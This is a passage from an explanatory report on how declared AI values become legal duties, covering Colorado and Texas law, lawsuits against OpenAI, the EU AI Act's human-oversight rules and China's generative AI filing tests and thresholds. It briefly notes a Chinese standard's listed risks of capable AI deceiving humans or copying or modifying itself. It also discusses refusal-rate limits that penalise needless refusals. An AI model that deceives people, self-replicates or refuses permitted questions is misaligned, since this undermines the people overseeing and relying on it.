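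No court ever applied that rule, because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, after the legislature's two chambers passed it 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, notes that Colorado's statutes no longer provide a defence for following the NIST framework. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

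Texas still has a NIST defence. Its Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enforcement provisions of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) highlights the Act's "intent" standard, under which a biased result alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. The Act also covers only a few listed harms and gives companies a chance to fix violations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*.

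Colorado's rule helped define what a careful company does. Texas mainly punishes intentional harm, so its defence instead rewards companies that look for their own violations. A company did not break the law in either state merely by ignoring the NIST framework.

A judge applying the Texas defence would face a version of the Shell problem. The NIST framework describes a process but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The judge could fairly easily check whether a developer tested its model and recorded the results, but the framework gives no threshold for deciding whether the remaining risk was too high. A company with thorough records and a dangerous product could therefore qualify for the defence. The defence still gives companies a reason to test their systems, and people injured by a product can still sue for ordinary negligence. In such a suit, the company could offer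 its compliance with the NIST framework as evidence of care, but the Texas defence would not decide the case.

### Safety policies in suits against OpenAI

Several people have sued OpenAI for negligence over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided whether published AI principles, or a developer's own safety policy, set the standard of care. The complaints contain only allegations, but they show how lawyers might use such documents.

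The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that the company could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations, because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Their argument resembles Hand's reasoning about the tugs, since a precaution was available and the possible harm was grave, and it doesn't depend on a declaration of values.

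In an amended complaint for Jacob Irwin, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is responsible for the company's safety mission and for publishing the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Here the Model Spec helps show who is responsible for safety, which is a more modest use than arguing that a model is negligently designed if it departs from the Model Spec.

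Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking". Under this American doctrine, a person who volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to help. For example, a developer that promises to alert a parent when a child is in danger might owe a duty to run the alerts properly. The claimant would usually have to show that someone relied on the promise or that the developer's carelessness increased the risk. If the promise was false when the developer made it, deception law may offer a simpler claim. Florida's attorney general began a June 2026 complaint against OpenAI by disputing the company's statements about its parental controls (Florida Attorney General, 2026).

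American courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by writing weaker rules. The Dutch district court avoided this problem by holding that the Guiding Principles counted whether or not Shell had endorsed them.

A company's own policies can still weaken its defence. Shell argued that it had no influence over its customers' emissions, and The Hague Court of Appeal replied that Shell had set targets for those emissions. Similarly, a developer that has published a procedure for interrupting conversations about self-harm would struggle to argue that interruption is impossible. A claimant would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm, which may be the hardest part of a case about suicide.

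## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In the Shell case, Dutch judges relied on non-binding texts because no statute specified how far the company had to cut its emissions. The EU published non-binding guidelines on AI in 2019 and passed a statute on the same subject in 2024, so readers can trace a single value from one text to the other.

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society, which wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines listed seven requirements. AI should support human choice and stay under human oversight, be safe and reliable, protect privacy and manage data well, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society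 and the environment, and someone should be accountable for its results. FERMA, a European federation of risk managers' associations, noted at the time that the Guidelines were not legally binding but could shape future EU law.

### How the guidelines became a bill

From June to December 2019, more than 350 companies and other organisations tried out the assessment list at the end of the Guidelines. The Commission reported the results in February 2020 in a white paper, a policy document that precedes legislation. The participants said that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

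The white paper proposed binding rules for high-risk AI only. They would cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. This list, which left out societal and environmental well-being, was already close to the list of duties in the final Act.

The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's April 2021 bill described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" and piloted by more than 350 organisations. This is better evidence of the guidelines' influence than the similarity of content on which Pasqua mostly relies, because the drafters named their source. They had a reason to stress it, though, since rules that hundreds of organisations had already tried looked less burdensome.

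Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* traces the ideas in the Guidelines to earlier sources. It describes a process of "norm diffusion", in which ethical norms spread informally and enter domestic law without a treaty. Burri starts with Isaac Asimov's science fiction about robots, then covers British principles for robotics from 2010, the work of engineers' associations and the Asilomar principles of 2017, which a group of AI professionals wrote. On this account, the expert group collected and ordered ideas that were already in circulation, and the Commission might have found many of them elsewhere.

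Lawmakers then took three years to pass the Act. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

### Which requirements became duties

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding on loans, or AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk.

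| Requirement in the 2019 Guidelines | Duty on providers of high-risk systems | What changed or stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system effectively | The Guidelines also wanted AI to "empower human beings". Article 14 aims only to limit risks. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Accurate, reliable and reproducible" became an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Reproducibility disappeared. |
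| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data | Article 10 mostly concerns the quality of data. Privacy remains a matter for data protection law. |
| Transparency | Article 12: automatic logs. Article 13: instructions for the deployer | The Guidelines wanted explanations suited to each person concerned. Article 13 serves the business customer. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: look for and reduce harmful bias in data. Article 16: accessibility for people with disabilities | "Unfair bias" became bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or leads to illegal discrimination. Diverse teams and consultation are voluntary. |
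| Societal and environmental well-being | None | It survives in Recital 27 and the voluntary codes of Article 95. |
| Accountability | Article 11: technical documentation. Article 17: quality management | "Redress" became a right to complain to an authority. The Act gives victims no right to compensation. |

Most of the requirements that became duties are things a company can test and document before a sale, which suits a law modelled on product safety rules. Enforcing the requirements that did not become duties would have required a regulator to judge whether a system is good for society. Narrowing "fairness" was probably the most important change of wording, because it tied a contested value to discrimination law that courts already apply.

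The seven requirements also appear together in the Act's preamble, which consists of recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain a law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own. Recital 27, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, describes the seven as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Recital 7, quoted in DATUREX's *Recital 7*, adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. A judge unsure what Article 14 means can therefore consult the Guidelines, but cannot fine anyone for breaching them.

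The same requirements are optional for every system that is not high-risk. *Article 95*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct through which companies voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk rules. These codes may also cover environmental impact and inclusive design.

### The general principles that Parliament wanted

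In June 2023 Parliament tried to put the principles into the body of the law. Its version added Article 4a, under which all operators "shall make their best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six principles. These were the Guidelines' seven requirements, minus accountability. The article covered every AI system and all foundation models, the large models on which other products run.

The same article then removed much of the principles' legal force. Providers of high-risk systems would satisfy the principles by following the specific requirements for those systems, and developers of foundation models by following the rules written for them. Operators of other systems could use standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The Council's version had no such article, and the final Act omitted it.

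Article 4a would have been about as binding as India's old promise to "endeavour" to provide schooling, so its omission spared developers little in the short run. It might have mattered more later, because a court could have used it to interpret a vague duty elsewhere in the Act, with more authority than a recital offers. Indian judges used their country's directive principles to interpret other rights, even though a clause denied the principles' enforcement. But those judges could read the principles into the right to life, whereas Article 4a would have expressly barred European judges from finding new duties.

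### Human oversight, from guideline to fine

According to the European Commission's summary, the Guidelines call for "proper oversight mechanisms" through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene in the design and monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, can decide when to use it or "not to use an AI system in a particular situation", and can override its decisions.

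Article 14 drops the three labels but keeps much of their content. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it requires that the person in charge be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, to override its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The 2019 assessment list also asked about a stop button and about people relying too much on AI, which Article 14 calls automation bias. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, although European machinery law required emergency stops long before 2019.

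The duty falls on the provider. If a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers under its own name, it must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, interpret a score, reject a ranking and stop the tool. The employer must separately assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the tool runs on another developer's model, that developer is not the tool's provider, but it must agree in writing with the company on what information and technical access it will supply.

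Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. This is much more definite than the guideline, but the provider can still choose whether to build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 does not require the recruiter to look at any particular ranking, so a tool could comply even if its users approve every result without reading it. It requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

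Providers show compliance mostly through documents. They must assess the human oversight measures in their technical documentation, describe them in the instructions for use, and keep the documentation for ten years. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, though regulators can demand the documentation afterwards. Recital 73, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override. This is highly relevant to autonomous AI agents, but Article 14 does not include it.

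Article 99 covers human oversight without naming it, by penalising breaches of Article 16, which lists the provider's duties, starting with compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. The maximum fine, as for breaches of Article 50, is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher in the wording that RGPD reproduces. A developer with a turnover of 50 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 1.5 billion euros. For small companies the maximum is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 300,000 euros.

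No provider owes this duty yet. It will first apply in December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines.

### Who decides what the vague words mean

The AI Act leaves the details of its requirements largely to standards bodies, a source of precision that the Shell case lacked. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards institutes, to write harmonised standards. Following them is voluntary, but once the Official Journal lists a standard, a high-risk system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that it works as well.

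A standard on human oversight could therefore matter more to an engineer than Article 14. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, where companies have the staff to take part but civil society groups often do not. Their concern is hard to dismiss, since deciding how much oversight is "effective" is partly a value judgment. But the courts have final authority to interpret the Act, and the Commission can write common specifications if no suitable standard appears.

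For developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, a code of practice serves a similar purpose. The 2021 bill had no chapter on these models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent. The 2019 Guidelines therefore had much less influence on the duties that bind the leading AI companies most directly than on the high-risk rules.

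Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

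The code adds deadlines, for example, to the Act's duty to report incidents. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Most large Western developers signed the code of practice, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies may legally refuse because they can prove compliance in another way. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to remove that power, and with it one way the code itself could have become binding. According to the amendment's preamble, codes of practice have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised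 standards, create no presumption of conformity.

### What applies now

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly changed the dates when rules take effect. Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's proposal in November 2025, when the rules on AI tools for CVs, exams and loans were due to apply the following August. The final text came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied.

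| Date | What applies from then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duty to promote AI literacy among staff | In force; the Omnibus loosened the literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency under Article 50 and the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | In force |
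| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by systems already on sale before August; ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or sexual abuse material involving children | In force |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | Date unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 to 15 for the uses in Annex III | Postponed from August 2026 |
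| 2 August 2028 | Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 |

KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) sets out the AI Act's original timetable, and ComplexDiscovery noted in 2026 that the general application date of 2 August had not changed.

The official reason for the delay was that standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards continues. Because lawmakers left the details to outside bodies, the duties could not easily start without the standards. The Commission could have written common specifications instead, so the delay was also a political decision.

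The postponement may last much longer than sixteen months for existing products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and under the Omnibus, one lawful sale exempts every later unit of the same type and model. The job-ranking tool could go on sale in November 2027 and stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

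Other changes also weakened duties. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. The lower cap on fines for small firms now also covers somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

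But the Omnibus also created duties. Its new ban on sexual images covers developers whose systems are not meant to produce them, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble justifies the ban by citing victims' dignity, among other grounds, and the spread of "nudification" apps. Because the ban is among the Act's prohibited practices, breaches fall in the highest band of fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The ban connects dignity to a duty on developers more directly than anything in the 2019 Guidelines, though the spread of the apps probably did more to bring it about than concern for dignity did.

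The AI Office can also now make a developer's commitments binding if the developer offers them while under investigation over a system built on its own model. Breaking a binding commitment can lead to a fine, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Ethics washing or preparation?

"Ethics washing" means using talk of ethics to avoid or delay regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group, made this accusation in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the Guidelines came out. He complained that industry dominated the group and that only four of its 52 members were ethicists. He had been asked to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final text lists "critical concerns" instead.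 Metzinger called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

Businesses liked the Guidelines. FERMA welcomed them, and the Commission's communication, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), reported that stakeholders on the whole appreciated their practical nature. This reception is weak evidence of ethics washing, because companies may welcome guidance for honest reasons, but it fits Metzinger's account of who shaped the text.

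The reply to this criticism is that a law followed, so if anyone hoped the Guidelines would make one unnecessary, that hope failed. Pasqua describes ideas "incubated in soft law" passing into binding rules, and the 2021 memorandum and the wording of Article 14 support him. Some of the red lines also returned in the Act, which bans social scoring and tightly limits live facial recognition by the police. The red line on autonomous weapons did not return, because the Act excludes military AI.

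It is harder to show that the Guidelines caused the law. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate for Commission president, and the EU had already shown with its 2016 data protection law that it was willing to regulate technology companies. The Commission would probably have proposed a bill without the Guidelines. They more plausibly affected the bill's content and speed, because the Commission had a list of requirements that hundreds of organisations had tried out, and it needed only two years to turn them into a bill.

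Metzinger's complaint that the Guidelines were vague has held up better than the suspicion that ethics would replace law. Drafters could copy the concrete requirements, such as stop buttons and the ability to override a decision, into an article of the Act. The requirement that AI benefit all human beings, including future generations, was too vague for a regulator to check and went into a recital. Vagueness does not explain every omission, though. The Guidelines also asked developers to involve the people affected throughout a system's life, and the Act leaves that voluntary even though a regulator could check it easily enough.

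## China: core socialist values as a test that AI models must pass

China turns its declared values into a duty on developers through market access. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public there has had to go through a regulator first and show, among other things, that its model respects the "core socialist values". In the EU, by contrast, most providers of high-risk AI will check their own compliance, and only from December 2027.

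### Twelve terms from a Party report

Hu Jintao, then leader of the Chinese Communist Party, presented the core socialist values in his report to the Party's 18th congress in 2012. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) sets out the official grouping of the twelve values. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are values for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are for individuals. The Party added the values to its constitution in 2017. In March 2018 the national legislature added them to the state constitution by 2,958 votes to two, so that under Article 24 the state "champions core socialist values".

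Article 24 of the constitution works much like a directive principle. It addresses the state, defines none of the twelve terms and sets no penalty. The AI rules cite the Cybersecurity Law and several other statutes as their legal basis, but not the constitution. The values became binding on developers through a regulation that seven government bodies wrote in a few months.

### The April draft and the July rules

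The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English in *Translation*. In July the agency and six other regulators issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August.

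| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (Article 4) | Generated content "shall reflect" them | Those who provide or use the service must "uphold" them |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
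| Accuracy | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalty where no other law sets one | Warning, order to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning, order to correct, then suspension |

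Most of the changes favoured developers. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) also notes that the regulators deleted a duty to make users register under their real identities.

Dropping the fine was probably one of the smallest concessions, though it looks like the biggest. The fine was at most about $14,000 (Teng, 2023) and would have applied only where no other law set a penalty. Regulators can still order a company to suspend its service, which would cost one with millions of users far more. Article 21 of the final text also refers regulators to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and to criminal law for the worst cases. This is a sanction link in its plainest form, because the Interim Measures contain almost no penalties of their own.

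Article 4 states what core socialist values require of developers. Directly after the duty to uphold them, it lists prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The July text added harm to the nation's image to the list. The list is much more precise than words like "harmony", but developers still couldn't tell from it how often a model may produce prohibited content.

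### Thirty-one risks and a 90% pass mark

In February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five items of Article 4 in order, so the test is easy to trace back to the regulation.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
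|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the state's image, promoting terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 20 |
| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

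The developer builds a library of keywords and three banks of test questions, draws random samples, and counts the results. In November 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took over the technical document's role and kept its main numbers.

| What the developer checks | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Threshold |
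|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None | None |
| Answers to general test questions | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, by hand | Not set | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
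| Training data, by software | Not set | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

These numbers do not all have the same force. The 2024 document recommended the sizes of the library and the question banks but required the samples and thresholds. Of the figures in the table, the 2025 standard puts only the 90% rate in its main text. The rest are in an appendix marked "for reference", together with the list of risks. The main text also bars developers from using any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

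The standard as a whole is also only recommended, which is what the "T" in its number means. The law firm Morrison Foerster classes the 2024 document as non-mandatory too. Developers follow both documents because they need to get through the filing, and regulators use the documents to judge applications.

### A worked example

The share of acceptable answers must be at least 90% in both human review and software screening. Suppose a company tests its model with 1,000 questions from its bank. Human reviewers find one of the 31 risks in 88 answers, so the rate is 91.2%. The company's software flags 104 answers, so the rate is 89.6% and the model fails.

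The company retrains the model, which now scores 94% and 93%. The model then takes two refusal tests. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, and passes the first. It also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%, and fails the second, because the limit is 15. The second test stops a developer from passing with a model that declines everything difficult. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to say something acceptable about these subjects.

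Filtering a model's output doesn't help it pass the 90% test, because both standards measure the model's own output before any other processing. The developer has to train the model itself to meet the threshold, and can use filters for the prohibited answers it still gives. Article 4 contains no 10% allowance, and nothing in the Interim Measures makes a good test result a defence, so a company with a 95% score could still be in breach if its service gave one user a prohibited answer.

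The pass rate also pools all the risks, so those with more questions count for more. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on privacy, or 1%, which is about ten in a sample of 1,000. The seven risks in the group on other people's rights together need only 140 questions, or 7%. If the developer wrote no more than the minimum, a model that failed all of those would still score about 93%. The eight risks under the core socialist values need at least 400 questions, or 20%, so a model that failed all of those would score no more than about 80%.

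### Filing before release

Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The wording of this criterion comes from 2018 rules for services such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. A general chatbot almost certainly meets the criterion.

According to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the company's application includes its rules for the staff who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The authorities then get access to the model before release and run their own tests, which need not match the standard. On this account, the process works as a licence, though it is called "filing".

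Several groups escape all or part of this:

- Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are outside the Interim Measures altogether. A bank that uses a model to summarise its own contracts has no duty under Article 4.
- Public services that could not influence opinion must obey Article 4 but do not have to file.
- Apps that call a model which has already been through the filing need only register with a local regulator.

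A foreign developer cannot avoid the rules by staying abroad. Article 20 lets the regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

The public record for 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of approvals. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the national filing in 2025, bringing the total since April 2024 to 748, and that another 330 apps registered locally that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the regulator announced 48 more services for January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice reports 72 for March and April. If no service had left the list, the national total was 868 by the end of April.

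These figures leave out the companies that failed or gave up, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from them. They do show that companies regularly use the filing process and can pass it. The Cyberspace Administration has also targeted services that skipped the filing, as part of a campaign against the misuse of AI that it began in April 2025.

### Does the test change what developers do?

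The standard changes how developers work. Bit Wise describes a white paper by Alibaba, published the same month as TC260-003, that sets out similar content controls, and reports that the Chinese technology company NetEase sells services to help developers comply. NetEase advises customers to exceed the standard, with 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of 97%, because provincial regulators often demand more than the written minimum. Companies that pay for this help presumably take the rule seriously.

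It is less clear how well the test finds bad answers. Developers run it themselves, and although they may hire an outside agency, industry insiders say almost none do. The questions are simple, and the standard does not require anyone to try to trick the model into a prohibited answer. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in a note on its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures in the 2025 standard are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

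The regulators' own tests partly make up for this, since a company that cheated on its paperwork would still need its model to pass them. Nobody has published results from those tests, so how much they catch is unknown.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This may partly explain why the requirements became less strict. An October 2023 draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), barred developers from building on any foundation model that had not been through the filing. The February 2024 version applied this ban only to services based on another company's model, and the national standard contains no such rule. TC260-003 required providers to act against a user who entered prohibited material three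 times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the national standard lets the provider choose the number.

On the three scales of legal force, obligation is high, and precision is unusually high for a rule about values. Delegation is harder to score because the Cyberspace Administration has wide power to interpret the values and decide which models pass, but it belongs to the state that declared the values, so it isn't the independent third party that Abbott and colleagues had in mind. The Indian and Irish judges who gave effect to constitutional values sometimes did so against the government's wishes, which the Chinese system is not built to allow.

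### Censorship and the official justification

Bit Wise's main criticism is that "political censorship is the bottom line for this standard", and there is good evidence for it. The keyword library must contain at least 200 keywords for each risk under the core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for privacy, copyright or health. The refusal tests don't cover those subjects either.

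The criticism needs some qualification, because the first group of risks also covers terrorism, violence and obscenity, which many countries restrict, and discrimination gets as many test questions per risk as politics does. But a ban on "harming the national image" can't be defended in the same way, because it covers true statements that embarrass the government. A developer that could lose its market over such statements will make its model avoid anything close to them.

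According to Articles 1 and 3 of the Interim Measures, the rules are meant to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and to give development and security equal weight. The introduction to the 2025 standard adds that generative AI has created many new risks, which make a safety baseline urgent. These are fair reasons to test models before release, but they do little to justify the political items on the list unless one already accepts that criticism of the political system is a security risk.

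In 2023, The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"* warned that the restrictions could leave the Chinese public with weaker AI than people in the West. The hundreds of services on the register show that the rules have not kept the market small, though the number does not measure their quality.

Whether the mechanism binds developers is a separate question from whether its values should. Someone who rejects the political items can still want a regulator to check a hiring model for age discrimination before it goes on sale, and the Chinese test shows that a government can turn a value as vague as "equality" into questions and a threshold. But the method is also dangerous, because an agency that can keep a product off the market, using tests that may go beyond the published standard, can enforce unpopular values as easily as popular ones.

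### The values without a test

Developers test their models against a list of prohibited content rather than against each of the twelve core socialist values by name, and only some of the values have a counterpart on the list. Equality has the closest match, in the nine kinds of discrimination. Patriotism loosely matches the ban on harming the national image, harmony the ban on undermining social stability, and integrity the ban on false information. Democracy, freedom, prosperity, justice, dedication and friendship have no counterpart. A model could pass without ever saying anything in favour of freedom, and some of the prohibitions restrict freedom of speech.

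The list is older than the AI rules. TC260-003 defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to existing rules on online content, which name 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types, and Bit Wise notes that these overlap substantially with the 31 risks. The core socialist values therefore served mostly as a heading for controls that Chinese internet companies already knew. This also helps to explain the speed, since the regulator already had a list of prohibited content, a filing system and penalties in other laws, and only needed to extend them to a new kind of product.

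China's AI-specific value declarations have had less effect. Morrison Foerster lists governance principles from 2019 and a code of ethics from 2021 as non-mandatory guidance. They call for AI that is "harmonious and friendly", "inclusive and open" and "secure and controllable". They also mention privacy and fairness, which Article 4 made requirements for developers, but no regulator has set a pass mark for friendliness or inclusiveness.

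TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to the risk that very capable AI might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no question bank, sample or threshold for any of these risks, and the 2025 national standard leaves the passage out.

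## South Korea and Japan: unenforced principles inside binding statutes

China's regulators wrote tests for only some of their declared values. South Korea put binding and non-binding norms into a single statute. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the government may publish ethics principles that nobody has to follow, but companies must tell users when a service runs on AI or risk a fine. Japan's 2025 AI law also gives companies a duty but sets no penalty for breaching it.

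### Two kinds of norm in one chapter

South Korea's National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, after an earlier bill had lapsed. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, explains the Act's mix of promotion and regulation as a political bargain. The Ministry of Science and ICT mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the AI industry, but needed to include duties on companies to win over civil society groups and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor in Seoul, is a critic who advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later worked on proposals to amend the Act. Still, Park's account fits the history of one clause. The ministry wanted the Act to declare an "allow first, regulate later" principle, much like the Indian sutra that ranks innovation above restraint. Activists objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting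 the clause in 2023, and lawmakers removed it.

The ethics principles and the main duties on companies are both in Chapter IV, titled "Ensuring AI ethics and trustworthiness" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (2026). Article 3, on basic principles, comes earlier.

| Article | Content | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Basic principles, for example that people affected by an AI's decision should be able to get a clear explanation | No penalty |
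| 27 | The government may publish ethics principles | No penalty |
| 28 | Companies and universities may set up their own ethics committees | No penalty |
| 31 | Tell users in advance about AI; label AI output | Fine for not telling users; an order for missing labels |
| 32 | Manage the risks of the largest AI systems and report to the ministry | Order |
| 34 | For "high-impact" AI: risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records | Order |
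| 35 | "Endeavor" to assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights | No penalty |
| 36 | Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative | Fine |

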